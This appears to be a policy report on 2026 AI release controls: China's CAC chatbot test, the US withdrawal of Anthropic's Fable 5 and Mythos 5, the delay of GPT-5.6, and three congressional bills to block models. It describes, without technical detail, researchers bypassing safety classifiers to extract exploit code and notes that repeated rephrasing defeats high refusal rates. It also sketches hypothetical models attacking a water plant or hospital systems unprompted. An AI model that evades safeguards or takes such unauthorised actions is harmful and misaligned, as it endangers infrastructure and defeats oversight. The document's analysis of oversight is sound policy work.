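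Officials may also have been lenient. Carnegie argues that Beijing tightens ideological control when it feels strong and relaxes it when it needs growth, so the review could become stricter or looser even if the published marks stay the same. Some local governments also have a financial stake in companies' success. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register.

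Much of the test concerns politics. The standard requires at least 400 of the 2,000 main questions to cover violations of "socialist core values", a category that includes terrorism and obscenity as well as subverting state power and harming the national image. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a 2024 Wall Street Journal report that about half of the questions models had to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Woo reports in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialised agencies now help companies pass.

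Another country could copy the sampling and pass marks but replace the political questions. It would also need to publish more than the CAC does. The public list gives little beyond each product's name, provider and number, so an outsider can't tell whether officials delayed a chatbot for giving dangerous medical advice or for criticising the government. Pi and colleagues also doubt whether officials can fully verify the detailed documents they receive.

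### How far it tests for catastrophic risk

The standard's list of 31 risks does not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Officials could treat instructions for a weapon as a threat to national security or as promoting terrorism, but a provider can meet the standard without testing whether its model gives such instructions. The standard's output tests check whether a model's answers contain forbidden content, not how much the model could help someone through the many steps of making a pathogen.

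Sources disagree about whether the Chinese rules cover AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that they do not. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents, notes that agents overlap with generative AI services, which must file. A company that offers an agent to the public may therefore need to file it, but meeting the standard's pass marks for outputs would show little about what the agent might do with access to a bank account or a computer network.

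The pass marks are also too low for the worst dangers. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a pathogen, someone who tries 20 different wordings has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the attempts are independent.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that China could extend its existing assessments to more severe threats. The CAC already has access to models before launch and can require providers to explain their training data and algorithms. It would need experts who can test for dangerous abilities, a separate and much stricter pass mark for each ability, and authority over models that a developer uses internally or publishes for download.

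## How the US government blocked and delayed AI models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from offering two models three days after their launch and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. No American law required developers to get approval first, and officials were still designing a voluntary review process at the time. Chinese companies, by contrast, know before they launch a chatbot that officials will test it.

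### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers the review of one danger, a model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

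Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for these abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that would get the model early.

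The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the model may stay with those partners, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order also doesn't explain what should happen if officials find a model too dangerous to release.

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for a licensing system, but they can still use powers they have under other laws. Under another clause, the order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking its own review timetable.

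The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to identify risks. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details about many models could become a target for attackers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a small number of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block a conversation when it appears to involve a harmful cybersecurity task.

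Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. He forbade the company to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reposted Bloomberg story. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

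Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and had heard nothing earlier about a threat to national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The administration says that Amazon had raised concerns about the safeguards and that Anthropic had not taken those concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

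Mythos came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models in a further letter on 30 June. Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

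Mythos returned before Fable, although it has fewer safeguards. Officials had approved the users of Mythos, whereas with Fable they had to judge whether the safeguards would hold against anyone who signed up.

### What the government knew about the safeguards

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick's letter did not mention these findings. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence and had inferred the government's probable concern from a report it obtained.

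Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later repeated the work with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic listed, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

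If these results are right, keeping Fable offline did little to protect the software in the report, since an attacker could use one of the other models. But someone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5, not just those of a model like GPT-5.5. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials might reasonably have treated a small flaw in Fable's safeguards as a warning of larger ones.

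Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones. It replied that Amazon's method got the model to do routine defensive work within that margin and revealed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. It also said that no tester had found a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and that narrow bypasses are probably unavoidable in any model. Requiring the withdrawal of every model with a narrow bypass would therefore keep all frontier models off the market.

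The Commerce Department has not published its own analysis, so outsiders can check Anthropic's argument only against Anthropic's evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. According to S&P Global's (2026) report on the hearing, he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the department that tests AI models.

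The government also had information from before the launch. Anthropic said that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. But no rule connected the test results to a decision. The tests had neither cleared Fable nor failed it, so Anthropic could not cite a pass, and officials had no agreed result to weigh Amazon's discovery against.

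### Using export law to recall a model

The government relied on export controls because it had no law for recalling an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. One is a statute that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export because a foreign military-intelligence service might obtain it.

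That regulation concerns military-intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick's ban covered foreign nationals of every country, so even a British hospital needed a licence. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the underlying technology is not transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

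Commerce could reply that access can reveal the technology indirectly. A foreign company might ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct much of the code. It is hard to see why distillation should count for more. The essay concludes that the directive's legal basis is "novel and uncertain".

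Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. Emergency orders can do most of their damage before a judge can consider them, so a developer's right to sue is a weak safeguard unless the courts can act within days.

The law the government chose also made the order a poor fit for the danger. The ban applied only to foreigners, although American criminals can exploit a weak safeguard just as easily. It also cut off foreign employees who might have helped repair the safeguard. Because Anthropic had to disable Mythos too, organisations could no longer use it to find their own vulnerabilities, while attackers could still use other companies' models. An order designed for this risk might have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to a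 weaker model and left Fable available for other requests.

### What Anthropic changed, and who checked it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and that the remaining answers are not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also interferes with harmless programming requests more often than the old one.

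Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's account is the only source for CAISI's view. If that account is accurate, the re-audit does not explain why the Commerce Department withdrew Fable, since the department's own testers at CAISI thought highly of the old safeguards. CAISI may have reached that view only after the ban, or Commerce may have had other evidence.

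The government also did not publish a standard that the corrected model had to meet. Liccardo, Obernolte and colleagues (2026), four House members from both parties, had sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*. They asked what criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide and when, and whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem before the ban. They also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models for the same ability. They requested answers by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary.

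The settlement covered more than repairing the classifier. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. Four days later, the company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, supply computing power for government research, and help write a common security standard for the industry. Some of this extended work Anthropic was already doing. Because the conditions have not been published, nobody outside the talks can tell which commitments the government required and which the company volunteered.

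Anthropic has since proposed a scale for grading bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first measure. A government could use the scale to decide when a report justifies an order, but unless it set the thresholds itself, it would be relying on companies that want few orders.

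### The request to delay GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. The White House asked it to limit the release to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities, according to CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released a limited preview to partners whose names it had shared with the government. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

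Altman publicly called the delay "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

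| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Legal form | A licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Reported reason | A way around Fable's safeguards | Advanced capabilities |
| Who had access | Nobody for 14 days, then approved organisations could use Mythos | Partners known to the government |
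| How long the restriction lasted | 18 days | 12 days |

OpenAI could legally have refused, but the request came within two weeks of the government shutting down a rival's best model. Kessler later linked the two. Asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

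An informal request has advantages, since OpenAI did not have to remove GPT-5.6 from products that customers were already using, and some partners could use it immediately. But a developer can find a request harder to challenge than an order, because there is no legal finding for a court to overturn. OpenAI also had less to repair than Anthropic. A company can fix a hole in a safeguard, but OpenAI was selling the model's advanced capabilities, so it could do little to shorten the wait except help officials finish their tests.

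### The unpublished August framework

In early August the White House announced it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration had no duty to publish a document just because it was unclassified. The benchmark and the threshold for covered models are classified under the executive order.

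Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies asked to continue A/B testing, in which different users try different versions of a product, without government interference during development. The White House agreed. The public had no chance to comment on this exception or to learn how large a test could be before it counted as a release.

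The framework covers closed models, which stay under the developer's control. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once released. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, argues that a scheme based on cooperation was never going to work on Chinese developers, whose best models are mostly open. Officials could instead use procurement rules or trade restrictions against those models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thinks the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies an advantage.

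The exemption is also backwards for safety. Checking models before release is most useful for open models, including American ones, because nobody can recall them. But the framework focuses on products that a company can still withdraw, as Anthropic did with Fable.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group supports rigorous testing but objects that officials are choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. A coalition of advocates made a similar request to the president on 9 September in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

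On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that officials had to provide. The framework is seven pages long. Officials said disclosing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the August remark implying that the framework was unclassified. The only legal authority they cited for the process was a draft executive order from May, which they also withheld.

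In most of the remaining records, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners it has cleared to use a model before its release. These 28 messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, about one every three days. Officials began approving customers more than a month before they finished the framework for doing so. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. Even if that justifies hiding the names, it does not obviously justify hiding how a company can become a partner. Early access to a frontier model is commercially valuable, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes a place on the whitelist as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America.

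### Holding models back from British testers

In September the White House used its influence over releases to restrict an outside evaluator, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes the explanation that the developers are "American companies".

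The government has a plausible security reason to want its own defenders to get access first. If a model can find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, each additional organisation with early access increases the risk that the model or its discoveries will leak. But the British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and its staff do not answer to the US Commerce Department. If the institute has to wait until American officials finish, it may have too little time to test the model before release. The developer and the public would then depend more on one government's unpublished judgement.

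### Whether this is licensing

The administration formally maintains that it runs no licensing system. Section 3(c) disclaims one, developers can ignore the framework, and officials can say they used existing export powers against a specific danger. Lutnick undercut this position when he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

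The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing". Officials decide what a model must achieve, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and developers have seen what may happen if they refuse. A conventional licensing agency would also have to publish criteria, give reasons and hear appeals, so companies now have the burdens of a licence with few of the protections. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Three bills before Congress would write blocking powers into law.

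Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to rule out. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June ban as further punishment. Policy analyst Dean Ball, who had worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security.

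The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence against a vendetta, since OpenAI was on much better terms with it. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order with criminal penalties. The difference might reflect favouritism, or it might be because officials acted on GPT-5.6 before its launch and on Fable after. Published reasons and results from the same tests on both models would have helped settle the question.

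Kahn also quotes critics of Anthropic, including Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who argued that a company that describes its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had said the original Mythos was too dangerous for a broad release. That warning explains why a report of a bypass alarmed officials, but it does not show that the bypass was serious.

A stronger defence of the government is that nobody else could have acted in time. The first Illinois audits were 18 months away, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August. Even if yearly audits had already been in force, the next one might have been months away. An attacker with a capable model could do serious damage in hours. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce used the tools it had and could still write narrower controls later.

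Anthropic accepts part of this argument. On the day of the ban, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Such a process could be quick without revealing anything to attackers. Officials could give the developer their evidence in confidence within a day and publish the criteria without describing the bypass. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash and still gave Boeing a list of faults to correct.

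Blocking models without agreed criteria also affects who is willing to look for flaws. Amazon's researchers usefully tested another company's safeguards, and their report led to a worldwide shutdown. A developer that expects the same treatment may give outsiders less access or delay telling officials about a bypass, and a competitor may exaggerate one. Anthropic responded by inviting outside researchers to submit more bypasses, but other companies might not, particularly if they cannot predict which reports would cost them weeks of sales.

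The need for speed is a good reason to act on weak evidence at first, but not once better evidence arrives. Suppose, using invented figures, that on 12 June there was a 5% chance that Amazon had found a serious breach, which would cause $1 billion of damage for each day Fable stayed online. The expected damage was $50 million a day, so a shutdown that cost users $20 million a day was worthwhile. Now suppose three days of tests showed that weaker models could do the same things, and the chance fell to 1%. The expected damage would fall to $10 million a day, and each further day of the ban would cost $10 million more than it saved. The first three days would have produced a net gain of $90 million and the next 15 a net loss of $150 million. If the ban had been set to lapse after three days unless officials gave Anthropic written reasons for extending it, someone would have had to weigh these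 costs and savings before the total losses exceeded the gains.

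## Three bills in Congress that would let the US government block a model

Two state legislatures passed bills to ban dangerous releases before Congress took up the idea. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 1047 would also have required safeguards, subject to outside audits, before release, according to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a legislative analysis of a later bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, although he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a clause that would have barred some risky releases, as the Carnegie Endowment reported the following month. The final law has no such ban. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws that California,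 New York and Illinois eventually enacted centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she originally led with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three proposals. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

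The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations (IVOs) | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No approval | Government approval | A model that meets federal safety standards |
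| How the government can stop a model | By blocking it if it is dangerous | By refusing approval | By an order from the Commerce Secretary |

### How FRONTIER would turn a finding into an order

Obernolte introduced the first version of FRONTIER, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

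| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish a risk plan and hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the company controls its risks well enough |

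The IVO's assessment would fill the main gap in the Illinois law, which lets a company follow a lax plan and still get a clean report. But the bill defines a model's protections as adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would therefore have to estimate the total benefits of a general-purpose model, which is one of the hardest problems in applying drug-style approval to AI. If it compared expected values, a model worth $50 billion to society could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion.

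The IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. If the IVO recommends corrections in a report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and its opinion must reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. The Under Secretary can order a new assessment at any time to check the corrections.

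A developer that refuses the IVO access or skips one of these steps can be fined up to $1 million a day, whereas Illinois can fine a company at most $3 million for a repeat violation. But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the recommended corrections. The developer must describe its response, and the IVO can call that response inadequate, but the model can stay on the market unless later regulations add a stronger duty or the Commerce Secretary intervenes.

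The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours, though the Secretary can also act without a referral. "Catastrophic risk" means much the same as in the Illinois law, and the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster itself could be years away. A court might read "imminent" more strictly. The model's benefits are not part of this test, so a model could satisfy its IVO and still face an order.

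The Secretary would usually begin with a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides that the danger is too urgent. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

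Each order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. If the developer asks the Secretary to lift the order, the Secretary must answer within 14 days. This gives developers a defined process for returning to the market. The EU AI Act has no such process, and Anthropic did not have one in June.

An order can also be much narrower than the June ban. The Secretary could restrict certain users or uses, or forbid deployment without a particular safeguard. By default, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

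No court takes part in issuing an order. The developer can ask the Secretary for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order normally stays in force during the case. The Attorney General can also ask the court to enforce an order. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one can face ten years in prison.

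The July version protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. An injured person would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO as careless as the French courts found TÜV to be would probably owe victims nothing. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had found the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer ignored. This gives IVOs a reason to report every weakness they find, which may offset some of the temptation to please the client, but serious weaknesses may get lost in a long list of minor ones.

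### What the revised FRONTIER changes

The biggest reported change concerns state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this clause targeted the California, New York and Illinois laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. It still relies on IVOs, gives the government a blocking power and sets no binding federal safety standards.

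Supporters of the July version wanted one national rule. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, said it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork". LawAI had opposed an earlier, broader draft from Trahan and Obernolte, and wanted it to override fewer state laws and give federal officials stronger powers. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), also called for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government.

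The bill may have lost Republican support because of the change. Obernolte, who has long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, is not formally backing the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. In September negotiations, senators were considering a similar bargain. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws.

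### MONITOR: approval before release

MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model could be released. IVOs would test the model, but the government would decide whether to approve it. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does through a nominally voluntary framework.

The bill would also shift the burden of proof. A model with inconclusive test results can stay on sale under FRONTIER, but MONITOR could keep it off the market. Hashim and colleagues do not describe the bill's deadlines, conditions or appeals, which would largely determine how much harm a mistaken refusal does. A refusal would do far less damage if the developer could fix the problem and challenge the decision within a month than if the decision were final.

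Schiff appears to have wanted more than verification before release. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said the law should require it. Such monitors could also catch dangers that arise before a company applies for approval.

### SAFE AI: government evaluators inside the companies

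The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before companies used them internally and before they released them. The models would have to meet government standards. If a model still seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could block its release.

An outline of the bill appeared on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs contrasts this with the current situation, in which companies write their own rules.

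Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated task, the hospital could claim compensation from the developer even though the hospital had never been a customer. Liability would work less well for disasters that cost more than the developer could pay.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, restrict AI development before there is a finished model to audit. CAISI could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities or the resources it uses to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would let it ban fully automated AI research.

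Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the evaluators might not start work until September 2028. The Secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately, but would have to rely on the companies, existing tests or whistleblowers to learn which models were dangerous. FRONTIER's July version could also take 18 months or more to bring in IVOs. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for them, and very large developers would have a year to hire one after the first suitable IVO was licensed.

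### One failed audit under three bills

Suppose a very large developer, Halden, plans to release a model called Lark on 1 June. On 1 May evaluators report that Lark took control of a simulated water plant in three of 20 attempts, even with its safeguards on. Halden says the simulation was unrealistic. The table shows what could happen under the July version of FRONTIER if the IVO considers the risk imminent. The dates of the orders are invented.

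| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The IVO sends its report to Halden and the Under Secretary |
| 4 May | Deadline for the IVO to refer Lark to the Commerce Secretary |
| 8 May | The Secretary hears from Halden, then provisionally bans the release |
| 18 May | Halden requests a hearing on the last possible day |
| 17 June | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 20 June | The Secretary issues a final order, and Halden can now challenge it in court |
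| 18 September | The order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

If the Secretary had not issued a final order by 22 June, the provisional order would have lapsed. The Secretary could not have issued another on the same facts, so Halden could have released Lark.

The outcome depends heavily on the word "imminent". If the IVO thought Lark was not adequately safe but the risk was not imminent, it would have no duty to refer the model to the Secretary. Halden could file its response by 31 May, attach the IVO's opinion that the response was inadequate, and launch Lark the next day.

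Under MONITOR, Halden could not release Lark on 1 June without approval, so the government would not need to issue an order to block it. A failed audit would be a strong reason to refuse approval. Halden would probably have to persuade officials that the simulation was misleading, whereas under FRONTIER the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the ban.

Under SAFE, government evaluators might have found the problem in February, before Halden's staff began using Lark. If a federal standard covered attacks on infrastructure, they could have compared the result with that standard, without deciding whether disaster was imminent. If Lark passed by mistake and later attacked a real water plant without instructions to do so, the plant's owner could sue Halden. The claim might be harder to win if a criminal had instructed Lark to attack, because the harm would partly reflect a person's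 intentions.

All three systems would need a sensible way to re-test Lark. Suppose Halden retrains it and the evaluators see no successful attack in another 20 attempts. If Lark still succeeded 13% of the time, there would be about a 6% chance of that result. After 300 attempts without a success, the evaluators could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, provided the tests resembled real attacks. An order that only required Halden to "pass a new test" would make it too easy to pass by luck, so the conditions for lifting the order should specify the number of attempts and who chooses them.

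### Whether a court or an agency should hold the veto

An agency can act faster than a court and employ people who understand the tests. It can also compare one developer's model with another's, whereas a judge usually sees only the evidence in a single case. A developer with better-paid experts than the government might persuade a judge that a dangerous model is safe.

The argument for having a court decide is that it would be independent of the department that wants the model blocked. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary issues the provisional order, appoints the hearing officer and makes the final decision. The courts can't consider ordinary objections to the order until the Secretary makes it final. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so an order of that length under this bill could end before any judge examined the evidence. The bill would have given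 Anthropic that evidence and a chance to answer it, but only from the department that had shut down its models.

The court's eventual review would also be limited to whether the Secretary had followed the law and explained the decision reasonably. Judges would not test the model again. That limit makes sense for close technical questions, but it would leave the developer with little protection if the Secretary's experts made a plausible mistake.

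Requiring a judge's approval need not stop the government from acting quickly. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours without hearing from the other side, and it usually expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could similarly let the Secretary block a model for 14 days without a judge's approval, then require approval to extend the block. The Secretary could act immediately, knowing that someone outside the department would soon check the evidence. Under this rule, the government would have had to defend the June ban in court by 26 June.

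### Private or government testers

Government evaluators do not lose a client when they fail a model. They can also use classified information that the government might not share with a private firm, such as what foreign intelligence services are trying to do with AI. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, like SAFE's sponsors, is looking to federal testing. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that would probably handle an AI bill.

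Supporters of IVOs reply that the government cannot hire enough experts at civil service salaries, while private firms can pay more and set up new teams quickly. Several IVOs might also find dangers that a single agency's methods would miss. But FRONTIER lets each very large developer choose its IVO, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a serious weakness. Congress could keep private testers and have the Under Secretary assign them to developers.

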